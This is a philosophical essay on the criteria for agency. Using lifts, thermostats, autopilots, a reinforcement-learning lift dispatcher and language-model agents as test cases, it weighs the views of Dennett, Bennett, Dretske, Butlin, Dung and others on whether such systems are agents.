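Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent also requires feedback. An agent must pursue its own agenda over time and act in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because the payslips it prints do not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then waits for somebody to start it again. A thermostat does qualify, though Franklin and Graesser place it at the low end of agency, with one or two senses, one action and an "absurdly simple" control structure. They put humans at the high end. They accept with some embarrassment that a thermostat counts as an agent, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes of a definition.

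This view relies on a generous interpretation of "own agenda", in which goals that another agent designed into a system count as the system's own. On that interpretation, a lift has an agenda. It also meets the other conditions, since each movement changes the position that its sensors detect next. An autopilot qualifies while it is engaged.

A system is an agent only in relation to some environment. Franklin and Graesser point out that a robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in a room without light. A lift with a dead floor sensor would presumably stop being an agent too, even though its rules had not changed. Their definition does not require learning. They mention another researcher's category of "regulation agents", which respond to each input as it arrives and neither plan nor learn. Most lifts and autopilots would fit this category.

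### Levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, ask for more. They require three things of an agent:

- *interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- *autonomy*: it can change state without a stimulus;
- *adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A lift is interactive because pressing a button adds a call to its list. It is autonomous in the rather weak sense that it closes its doors after a set time whether or not anyone does anything. It is harder to call a lift adaptable, because collective control follows the same rules throughout the lift's life.

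Floridi and Sanders add, however, that a system meets or fails these criteria only at a *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. For example, suppose an observer of an autopilot with integral control can see the aircraft's height and the commanded climb, but not the running total of past errors. An error of 20 feet produces one command at first and a bigger one a minute later, so to this observer the autopilot seems to have changed its rule in response to experience. An engineer who can see the total will say that the rule has stayed the same and only one of its inputs has grown.

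The same reasoning applies to learned systems. Floridi and Sanders note that software that learns looks adaptable to someone who watches its interactions, but turns out to follow fixed rules when someone reads the code. This helps defend the view that lifts are agents. Anyone who denies that a lift adapts because engineers know its rules should say the same about a lift dispatcher during training, because its researchers know the rule for updating its estimates. An opponent would have to reply that some levels of abstraction suit the question better than others, which is probably true but needs an argument.

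Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. They call an agent "moral" if it can cause moral good or evil, and such an agent is *accountable* for what it does. To be *responsible*, and so deserve praise or blame, it would also need intentions and other mental states. In their example, a search-and-rescue dog is playing a game and bears no moral responsibility, yet it is a source of good when it finds somebody alive. The proper response to an accountable machine that causes harm is to modify it, cut it off from others or delete it.

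If a lift qualified as an agent at some level of abstraction, it could be accountable in this sense for crushing somebody's hand, and its owner would repair it, lock it off or scrap it. But owners did all this to dangerous boilers without calling the boilers accountable, and the word normally implies that somebody can give an account of what happened. The distinction helps identify where a harm came from, but it doesn't settle who should answer for it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) criticises Floridi and Sanders for not exploring in depth whether a designer remains responsible for a machine that rewrites its own program.

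### The intentional stance

None of the definitions so far mentions beliefs or desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added them, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971), without requiring anything mysterious inside the machine. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

From the *physical stance*, a person predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, she assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do. This lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, she treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs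 were true.

The physical, design and intentional stances all work on a lift. An electrician who traces the current through a stuck relay is using the physical stance. Someone who knows the rules of collective control can use the design stance to list the next five stops. A passenger who knows neither the wiring nor the rules can use the intentional stance. She may think, "It knows I'm on the fourth floor, but it wants to drop the others off first," and she will usually be right to expect the car to come back for her.

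Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense". People object that this makes belief depend on the observer's ignorance, since a sufficiently clever physicist could predict the behaviour without the strategy. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they see only the movements, they miss something real, because a different broker could have placed the order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. The observer chooses whether to use the strategy, but how well it works is an objective matter.

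Dennett says that a thermostat will turn the boiler off as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He knows that this sounds absurd and qualifies it. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its makers could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate depth or speed equally well, so at most it "believes" that something or other is too high or too low.

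Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers add an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. They let it choose its own fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable supplier. Each addition leaves fewer things the mechanism could control other than the temperature of a room, and makes it more natural to say that its states are *about* heat. Dennett writes that there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a system that really represents the world. But he adds that the differences of degree are so great that we learn very little about how a person works from understanding a thermostat.

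The intentional stance has limits even with simple machines. In sinking air, an autopilot with only proportional control can stay 20 feet below its target of 10,000 feet. A rational agent that wanted to be at 10,000 feet and believed it was at 9,980 would climb, but the autopilot does not. The design stance predicts this exactly from the control formula. It would also be unsafe to predict that the autopilot will avoid a mountain from its supposed desire to stay in one piece. The intentional stance works well for an autopilot only when the observer already knows roughly how it works and adjusts the attributed beliefs and desires to fit.

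### Why attribution comes cheaply

People adopt the intentional stance with little encouragement. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They asked the first group, of 34, simply to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, nearly always as people. In a typical account, the big triangle was a bully who fought the small one and chased the disc around a house.

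Someone who says that a lift "wants" to go up is reporting how the lift strikes her. The moving triangles in Heider and Simmel's film can produce the same impression, so the impression is poor evidence that the lift wants anything. This is a weaker objection to Dennett than it may appear, because his criterion is whether treating a thing as having beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, not how easily people do so. The triangles' movements also had real intentions behind them, because Heider and Simmel planned every one, just as engineers plan what a lift will do.

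Still, the criterion is useful only if it excludes something. Dennett tests it on a lectern, which he could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett rejects it because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were made up to match. His reasoning also counts against treating lifts as agents, because someone who knows the rules of collective control gains nothing by attributing beliefs and desires to a lift.

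### Bennett's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned this worry into a rule in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. He argues that where a single mechanism accounts for every case of a thing's behaviour, describing that behaviour in terms of wants is false, however entertaining. Dennett would say that a thermostat tries to keep a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Bennett says instead that the thermostat's switch closes when the switch's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. This covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, and a simple physical account of the switch explains it.

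Bennett calls his requirement the *unity condition*. A system really has thoughts and wants only if some range of its behaviour shares a goal and no single mechanism explains that same range. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep very still, after a smell on one occasion and a sound on another. Each of these behaviours was likely to get it food. A physiologist could explain any one of them in greater depth, but would miss what they have in common. A chameleon that catches flies seems to want them and to know how to get them. Bennett expects that most people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if it turned out that one fairly simple mechanism linked the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue.

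Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, says that whether something has wants depends only on how complex its patterns of behaviour are, and in what way. It doesn't matter whether the thing is an animal or an artefact, or whether anybody has found the mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett had to correct Donald Davidson on the mechanism, because Davidson took him to mean that an animal could lose its wants when a scientist made a discovery. Bennett even grants that the thermostat displays the "bare skeleton" of an intentional system, since it does something that tends to bring about a certain result. A vending machine lacks even that, because nothing it does gets coins into it.

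An ordinary lift does poorly on this condition because a short set of rules links its inputs to its outputs. Bennett treats cases that differ only in a few settings as one kind, so calls from floors 6 and 8 do not count as two different routes to a goal. The lift has several mechanisms, including the controller, the levelling device and the door interlock, but they do separate jobs, whereas running and digging are alternative ways to do the same job. An autopilot does no better, because its formula explains everything that "trying to stay at 10,000 feet" was meant to explain.

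An AI agent that has to book a lift repair may be different. Searching a maintenance log and asking the manager a question have little in common except that each is likely to get the lift repaired. The unity condition concerns whether any mechanism picks out these repair-seeking steps as a group. A critic could object that text prediction does, because the language model produces every step that way, but it also produces poems and invoices that way, so text prediction does not single out the repair-seeking steps. By Bennett's standard, the AI agent is therefore a better candidate for having wants than a lift is, though someone who thinks that wants require feeling or a body will not be persuaded.

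Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that the unity condition draws a line that does not exist. Bennett was looking for genuine intentional systems, but Dennett held that all systems, including humans, only approximate that ideal, just as real bearings only approximate frictionless ones. Some engineers are brilliant and others act mostly from habit, and nobody can say exactly how sensitive to reasons an engineer must be to count as a genuine intentional system. One theorist may see a single unifying goal where another sees shorthand for a long list of separate reflexes.

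Bennett and Dennett are closer than their exchange suggests. Bennett had already said that his condition is a matter of degree and that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Dennett keeps the thermostat at the bottom of the scale. Bennett's verdict seems better for a lift, since we can drop the word "wants" without losing any predictions. However, his objection does not count against the claim that a lift has a purpose in the cybernetic sense. Even if one mechanism explains everything the lift does, that mechanism can still be a feedback loop.

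### Where to draw the boundary

Floridi and Sanders tied agency to a level of abstraction. Abel, Barreto and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, take the idea further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They adopt four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that applying each one requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together, the four choices make up a *reference frame*.

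*Individuality* requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling her way with a stick, who may count the stick as part of herself or as part of the world.

*Source of action* requires the action to originate in the system, as it does when a bird flaps its wings but not when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. To judge whether a system meets this condition, the observer has to choose which causes to consider.

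*Normativity* requires goals that regulate what the system does. (Barandiaran himself wants these norms to be the system's own.) But observers can find a goal in anything. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result from the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour. If a system gets a reward of zero whatever it does, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for useful ones.

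*Adaptivity* requires the system's inputs to influence its outputs in the right way. A system with a fixed policy responds differently to different situations, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

A lift shows how much depends on the first choice. The table applies the other three conditions to three possible boundaries.

| Boundary drawn round | Source of its own action? | Has a goal? | Adapts? |
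|---|---|---|---|
| The car alone | No; a motor outside the boundary moves it | Hardly; the controller that stores the calls is outside too | Its movements vary with the calls, but only because something else moves it |
| The dispatcher | Yes, if assigning a car is an action; no, if acting means moving something | Short waits, if a goal that engineers chose will do | Yes, if any change of output counts; no, if its rules have to change |
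| The building and its staff | Yes; the motors, the dispatcher and the people are all inside | Moving people between floors, among many others | Yes, even strictly, because the manager can alter the dispatching rules after complaints |

The building is the strongest candidate for agency, but mainly because it has people in it, so it gives little support to the view that the *machine* is an agent.

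Agency can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues do call the choice of frame arbitrary. A passenger standing in a rising lift is at rest relative to the car and moving relative to the building, and both statements are true regardless of anybody's opinion. Likewise, once two people agree to draw the boundary round the dispatcher and to count any change of output as adapting, the facts determine whether it adapts.

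The comparison with motion makes the theory look somewhat more rigorous than it is, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rules. They say that their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim to later work. They show that many systems count as agents in one frame and not in another, but this doesn't establish that both frames are equally reasonable. The frame that credits a rock with a public relations strategy is clearly worse, since it helps nobody to predict or explain anything. They suggest that predictive power, Dennett's criterion, might be a principle for choosing among frames, but they do not commit to it.

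Although still informal, the argument is useful in practice because it shows that a lift and an AI system should be compared on the same terms. A lift has designers and a maintenance firm, just as an AI system has its training and a company that keeps updating it. It is easy to count these only for the AI system and judge the lift as a finished machine with fixed rules, which makes the AI system look far more adaptive.

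### Two formal tests

Computer scientists have tried to replace some of these judgements with calculation. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a contest between two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation states directly which output follows each input. An "agent" explanation states a goal, and predicts that the system will do whatever best achieves it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the odds:

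odds of agent against device = (prior odds) × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if device)

Each kind of explanation includes many particular ones, and simpler ones get more weight. Suppose, for example, that each extra binary digit needed to write an explanation halves its weight. Suppose also that the device explanation of a thermostat, "close below 66, open above 70", takes 10 digits, while the agent explanation takes 14 because it has to state a preferred temperature and describe how the boiler affects the room. If both predict the record perfectly and nothing else favours either, the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, that the thermostat is a device. This puts Bennett's objection in numerical form, since adding a goal lowers an explanation's weight if it makes the explanation longer but no more accurate.

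A robot that reaches its charger from anywhere in a cluttered building could count as an agent, because one goal would cover all its journeys, whereas a device explanation might need a separate list of turns for each. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency "relative" in their subtitle because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. A language with a short word for "thermostat-like goal", for example, would shift the odds towards classing a thermostat as an agent.

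Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Besides a record of the system's behaviour, the tester needs a causal diagram that includes the system's policy and how its actions affect the world.

The test for agency is whether a system's policy would change if its actions had a different effect. Opening a window in winter makes a thermostat run the boiler for longer, but its policy is still to close the switch when the room is cold. The thermostat fails the test because it would keep this policy even if the switch were wired to an air conditioner, which would make the room colder. An electrician who knew about the air conditioner would have reversed the switch, so in a diagram that includes her and her decisions, the agent is the electrician, not the thermostat.

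The same experiment would be strong evidence against the thermostat being an agent in Orseau's comparison. A system that wanted warmth and understood the new wiring would open the switch in a cold room. Suppose each explanation allows a one in ten chance that the system does the opposite of what it predicts. Each time the switch closes in the cold, the odds in favour of "device" are multiplied by nine, so three independent trials multiply them by 729. Without the rewiring, both explanations would predict the same behaviour.

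The tests could disagree about the Amsterdam lift dispatcher. If somebody had swapped the wires for cars B and C after its training, it would have kept sending the wrong car, so the finished network fails Kenton's test, as the thermostat does. If the wires had been swapped before training, trial and error would have produced a different policy, so the dispatcher passes when the diagram includes its training. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues as accepting that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables. Orseau's test does not depend on the training. It could count even the finished network as an agent, if "keep waits short" were the most economical way to predict what the network does. Fred Dretske made learning a requirement for agency, and someone who likewise thinks the dispatcher's history matters will prefer Kenton's test with the training included.

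## The view that agency begins with learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that agency begins with learning. He defined action as behaviour governed by thought, and argued in work from the 1980s and 1990s that thought can govern what a system does only if the system has learned. This rules out conventional lifts and autopilots, because people wrote their rules in advance. The view allows that animals can be agents and, in a later version, that some AI systems can be too.

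### Dretske's three conditions

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's account. A system's output is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

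For example, a bird explores a yard and pecks at whatever it finds. Whenever it sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. Red pellets taste good, so pecking in that state is rewarded, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would seldom have been rewarded and no connection would have formed. The bird now eats red pellets selectively, and Dretske counts this as an action.

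Dretske includes the third condition because he wants the *content* of a thought to explain the behaviour. A shout of "Fire!" may wake a baby, but any other word shouted as loudly would do the same. The bird's visual state causes pecking because that state has occurred with red pellets in the past. Dretske thinks this same connection gives the state its meaning, so he is willing to say that the bird pecks because it believes there is a red pellet in front of it.

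A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with a cold room and switches on the heating. But its makers set up the link, so the thermostat fails the second condition. Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must register the season and trigger the change, but the plant inherited this response rather than learning it.

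A lift's floor sensor and an autopilot's pressure sensor are like the thermostat in this respect. An autopilot with integral control does not learn, although its commands depend on a running total of past errors. It applies the same formula throughout a flight, even as the total changes. Räz (2016) explains in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that a system that learns must be influenced by its past, but that this influence alone does not amount to learning or give the system control.

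Dretske did not think his account allowed for artificial agents. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing comes from a designer. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial neural networks that learn.

### Could design or evolution do the same job?

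In 1991 Daniel Dennett asked why the link between a state and a response has to come from learning. Evolution can wire an animal to respond to a state because that state has accompanied food over many generations. An engineer can wire a thermostat for a similar reason. In both cases the link exists because the state carries useful information, which seemed to be the point of Dretske's third condition.

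Animals with inborn skills strengthen the objection. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the sea without having practised. Dretske would have to deny that its first crawl is an action, although it looks at least as purposeful as a bird's pecking.

One reply is that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and it will not persuade Franklin and Graesser, who already accept that a thermostat is an agent. He thinks a better reply might appeal to "autonomy" in Russell and Norvig's sense of independence from the designer's knowledge. The thermostat's makers knew that cold rooms need heating and built that knowledge in, whereas the bird learned about red pellets for itself. Butlin admits that this does not fully justify the learning requirement, but he grants it to Dretske.

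Räz gives a fuller answer. He argues that an agent must control what it does, and that it has this control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour belongs to it. A mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. In his view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent but becomes one by acting on the world and noticing how the world responds.

He illustrates this with a simple learning program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program, and it learns from rewards which move goes with which arrow. If a programmer had typed in the answers, the program would have blocked every attack from the first round, but the programmer would have controlled its responses. As the program learns, that control passes from its designers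 to the program. Räz points out that Dennett himself described this kind of handover in 2003.

Räz's argument works best for particular responses. The designers did not decide how the program would respond to a left arrow, but they decided to reward it for blocking attacks, and they wrote the rule by which rewards change it. They gave up only part of their control. If ownership depends on how much control the designers keep, it seems to come in degrees, and it is hard to see why agency should begin at one particular point. The turtle also remains a problem, because nobody else was controlling its first crawl and no designer had to hand control over.

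### Butlin's amendment

Butlin accepts that agents must learn, but he argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His main example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet assigned a probability to each category, received the correct label and adjusted its internal numbers to make that label more likely next time. Eventually a certain pattern of activity correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda". It caused that output *because* it correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions.

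But AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. It performs a function, as a heart does, and a heart is not an agent. Butlin traces this to supervised learning, in which the system's output has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system's output helps determine the next situation it faces. To do well, it often has to take actions with *instrumental value*, which bring no reward now but lead to situations in which it can get more reward later.

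An invented example shows how a system can learn this. Just before nine o'clock, an idle lift is at the top of an office building. Going down to the ground floor uses electricity, so its reward is −1. There, the lift can pick up arriving workers for a reward of 5. Staying at the top earns 0. The lift learns by Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action by adding the reward just received to the best estimate for the next situation. All the estimates start at 0. For simplicity, later rewards count in full and each new estimate replaces the old one.

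The first time the lift goes down, its estimate for going down falls to −1, because it has not yet learned what it can do on the ground floor. It then picks up the workers, and its estimate for doing that rises to 5. The next time it happens to try going down, the estimate becomes −1 + 5, or 4. This is higher than the 0 for staying put, so from then on the lift normally goes down before nine, because going down lets it pick up the workers.

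Butlin builds this into his definition, which he calls the *instrumental view*. A system is an agent if and only if:

1. at least some of the time, it responds differently to different inputs because of a process that involves learning; and
2. that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

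The table gives his verdicts on several kinds of system.

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier | No | Its training took no account of how an output might affect later inputs |
| DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score | Yes | It learned to make moves that led to points later |
| A learner that builds a model of its environment and uses it to look ahead | Yes | It learned the model and compares whole sequences of actions |
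| A planner whose programmer supplied the model | No | It looks ahead but has not learned |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Not usually | Playing one machine does not change the situation it faces next |
| A reinforcement learner frozen after training | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |

The verdict on the planner is the hardest of these to accept. According to Butlin, a robot that has a complete map of a building and calculates the shortest route to its charger is not an agent. On this view, it would be an agent if it had explored the building and drawn an identical map itself, even though it would use the map in the same way and take the same route.

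The amendment also makes agency depend on technical details. If the lift's designers had set its discount to zero, so that it ignored later rewards, its estimate for going down would have stayed at −1. It would still have been doing reinforcement learning, but without sensitivity to instrumental value. A single setting therefore seems able to determine whether a system becomes an agent.

Butlin considers two ways to treat a frozen system. The first defines agents as things that can learn in the right way, so a system is an agent before training, when its outputs may be random, and stops being one when engineers freeze it. He prefers the second, which starts from actions, defined as outputs with the right kind of history. A system then becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and remains one after learning stops. On this account, the Amsterdam lift dispatcher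 was still an agent in its final tests, because it had learned in training to keep lifts free for later calls.

### Acting for reasons

The instrumental view concerns minimal agency and does not require beliefs, desires or intentions. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the stronger claim that systems that use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

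A lift dispatcher's model might predict that sending car B to floor 7 will leave no car to serve the ground floor at nine. The dispatcher compares this outcome with the likely results of sending car C, and sends C. Given the dispatcher's goal, the prediction counts in favour of sending C, and the dispatcher used it to choose C. A *model-free* dispatcher, such as one that uses Q-learning, has only a number for each option. It may also send C, but it contains no separate representation of what would happen on the ground floor.

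Psychologists look for a similar difference in animals. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat immediately presses less, it was probably responding to the food's value. If it keeps pressing until it relearns what the lever delivers, it was acting from habit. Similarly, if a dispatcher's owner doubled the penalty for using electricity, a dispatcher with a model could adjust at once, but a model-free one would need more training.

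In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that Butlin has described a sophisticated way of pursuing goals but not action for reasons. The brain makes many calculations about possible movements that the person cannot experience or reflect on, and Dung does not want to count all of these as the person's reasons. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. A dispatcher that compares predicted waiting times does not do this.

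Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, disagree with Butlin in the opposite direction, arguing that even model-free learners can have intent. They use the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning. People also do many things intentionally out of habit, such as braking at a red light.

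It is hard to identify a belief in a Q-learning system. The system combines how likely an action is to lead to various results with how good those results are, and stores only the total. A person who brakes out of habit, by contrast, can usually say what braking does, and she would still know it if she no longer wanted to stop. Dung requires a system's beliefs to be separable from its desires, so that the same belief can serve different goals. A single total does not meet that requirement, which gives some support to Butlin's view that only systems with models act for reasons.

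### Three lifts that behave identically

Butlin's emphasis on history has the strange consequence that systems which behave identically can differ in whether they are agents. For example, three identical buildings might each have a lift that no longer changes and that responds in the same way as the others to every possible set of calls. Engineers wrote the rules of the *coded* lift by hand. The *trained* lift got its policy through reinforcement learning, with rewards for short waits. The makers of the *copied* lift recorded what the trained lift did in every situation, then used supervised learning to produce a network with the same outputs.

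On the instrumental view, only the trained lift is an agent. Just before nine, each lift sends its idle car to the ground floor. The coded lift does so because an engineer anticipated the morning rush, the trained lift because this led to higher rewards during training, and the copied lift because "go down" was the recorded answer. Going down also shortens waits in the copied lift's building, but this played no part in its training. It would have learned to stay at the top just as readily if that had been the recorded answer. Butlin argues that to speak of instrumental value in such a copy is only "an interpretative gloss" on the function its makers trained it to match.

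Butlin's best argument that history matters comes from biology. On a common view, the function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. This history also explains why a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning and not just behaving differently. Butlin thinks learning can set standards of success in a similar way.

Suppose all three lifts neglect floor 12 at lunchtime, because the trained lift learned a bad habit that the coded lift's engineers happened to write into their rules too. The trained lift is doing badly by the standard of its training, which rewarded short waits. The copied lift is doing perfectly by the standard of its training, which was to match the recording. Whether the coded lift is making a mistake depends on what its engineers intended. So although the lifts behave identically, what counts as a mistake for each one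 depends on its history.

This shows that history can set a standard, but agency might still depend on what a system can do now. A building manager who wants to predict waiting times doesn't need to know the lifts' histories, because all three lifts will behave the same way tomorrow. The histories become useful to her only if the building changes. If a firm with a thousand employees moves into floor 12, she can retrain the trained lift with its old rewards and expect it to improve, but retraining the copied lift on its old recording would change nothing.

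Copying trained software raises another problem. Suppose a company installs the trained lift's software in a hundred more buildings. None of the new controllers has learned anything, and Butlin says that his claims concern particular running systems, not algorithms in the abstract. He could reply that the new controllers contain the same numbers that the rewards selected, much as an animal inherits genes that natural selection favoured. The lift trained to match a recording has different numbers, which were selected for matching it. That seems a fair distinction, and Butlin needs something like it, because companies routinely train a system once and run many copies.

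But if the same numbers had come together by accident, the resulting lift would not be an agent. Butlin likewise holds that a "swampman", an imagined exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. On this view, it could walk into town and order lunch without performing any actions. Many people will think this counts against a test based on history.

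*Agency as a functional kind*, since published in *Mind & Language* (2026), defines agency by what a system can do. An agent must be able to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, or roughly, to work out what would happen if it did something else. The planner with a ready-made map would presumably pass, and none of the three lifts would pass if each just looks up its response. Butlin objects that tests based on reasoning in the moment have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much of it, but this is a problem only for people who already think that DQN is an agent.

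### Does training make an AI agent an agent?

Butlin concluded that the language models of 2022 were not agents if they had learned only to predict text. During that training, the next word comes from an existing document, whatever the model predicted. That word then serves as feedback, so the process is much like AlexNet's training. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and selecting words for their later effects could be useful. But the model has had no opportunity to learn to do so. To become an agent, it would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

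Developers can now provide both by training a language model with reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. For example, they give the model a faulty program and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. Each tool request determines what the model reads next, and the model receives a reward at the end if the program passes its tests. Opening the right file isn't rewarded directly, but training makes the model more likely to do it again because successful attempts tend to include that step.

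This resembles Monte Carlo control, a simple method in which a system records how much reward followed each action and then favours the actions with the best averages. Butlin says that Monte Carlo control is sufficient for agency, even though the system never represents which situation an action leads to. An AI agent that learned its behaviour through multi-step training would therefore pass his test. When it checks a repair firm's calendar before proposing a date, it may do so because checking first has led to success.

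Other kinds of training are harder to classify. Developers often have people judge a model's complete answers, then use reinforcement learning to make well-liked answers more likely. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model resembles the program choosing among slot machines, because each answer earns a score but doesn't affect later inputs. The case for calling the model an agent is stronger if each word counts as an output, since earlier words do affect later inputs. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a model adjusted in this way, but does not say which description is right.

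An AI agent may also learn by imitating records of another system's successful work, which puts it in the same position as the copied lift. An intermediate method is to train a model on its own successful chains of reasoning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention this method in connection with work by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022. Each training step is supervised, but success determines which attempts the model learns from. It seems reasonable to count this method as sensitive to instrumental value, provided the steps within an attempt count as separate outputs.

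Many models go through several of these stages, and companies seldom publish enough detail to show which stage produced a particular behaviour. Of two AI systems that work in the same way, only one might therefore be an agent on Butlin's account, and users could not tell which. His account also does not separate lifts from AI, because it counts a lift dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning as an agent but not a language model trained only to predict text.

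### Agency by degrees

Dung agrees that learning matters but does not make it the starting point. He describes a system's agency as a profile on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is seeking or maintaining certain states in many different circumstances. A system has this in a minimal form if attributing goals to it helps people to predict, understand or control its behaviour. It has more if it works out the value of possible outcomes before it acts.
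- *Autonomy* is functioning without somebody's intentional intervention. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start its own activity, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without help. A system lacks it if a person has to carry out its suggestions, has a little if a person supervises and corrects it, and has a lot if it acts directly on the physical world without help or monitoring.
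- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another in pursuit of a goal, or predicting far ahead. Following Butlin, Dung requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons, in the demanding sense that he uses against Butlin.

A system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. A table is not an agent because it does nothing, and a pocket calculator is not one because it has no state that it keeps seeking. A system that has a goal can score high on some of the other dimensions and low on others. For example, someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but may score as high as anyone else on the rest.

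The table rates four machines. The ratings are an application of Dung's criteria, not his own, and several are debatable.

| Dimension | Lift under collective control | Autopilot holding altitude | Amsterdam lift dispatcher | AI agent that books repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: reaches the requested floor from any other | Minimal: returns to its altitude after a disturbance | Minimal: its choices tend to keep waits short | Minimal or higher: it may compare outcomes before acting |
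| Autonomy | Very low: waits for a button and follows written rules | Low: corrects itself continuously once the crew engages it, but does not learn | Mixed: waits for a call, but learned its policy | Mixed: waits for a request, then takes many steps using a learned policy |
| Efficacy | High: moves people without supervision | Low to moderate: moves the aircraft, but the crew supervises | Low: controlled only simulated lifts | Low if a person approves each booking, higher if not |
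| Planning | None: its rules are not learned | None, for the same reason | Minimal: learned to allow for later calls | Minimal or higher, if it learned from multi-step tasks |
| Intentionality | None | None | None | Disputed: it can discuss reasons, but this may not show that it acts for them |

In Dung's account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If a manager has to approve the AI agent's bookings, the agent scores higher than the lift on planning but lower on efficacy, so neither has more agency overall. Which one has more agency depends on the dimension being compared.

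All four machines are agents in Dung's minimal sense. He would probably have to accept this about the lift, although, given Bennett's objection, attributing a goal to it may add little for anyone who knows its rules. Dretske and Butlin would exclude both the lift and the autopilot. They and Dung could agree on every fact about these machines and still disagree about whether to call the low end of the scale "agency".

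Dung's treatment of learning is not entirely consistent with his aim of keeping an account of agency neutral about origins, so that evolution, design or something else could produce an agent. He says that instrumental behaviour counts towards planning only if the system learned it, because planning requires flexibility and a system with fixed responses lacks it. But the Amsterdam dispatcher's responses were also fixed by the time of its final tests. If planning depends on present flexibility, the dispatcher's planning score should have dropped to zero when training ended.

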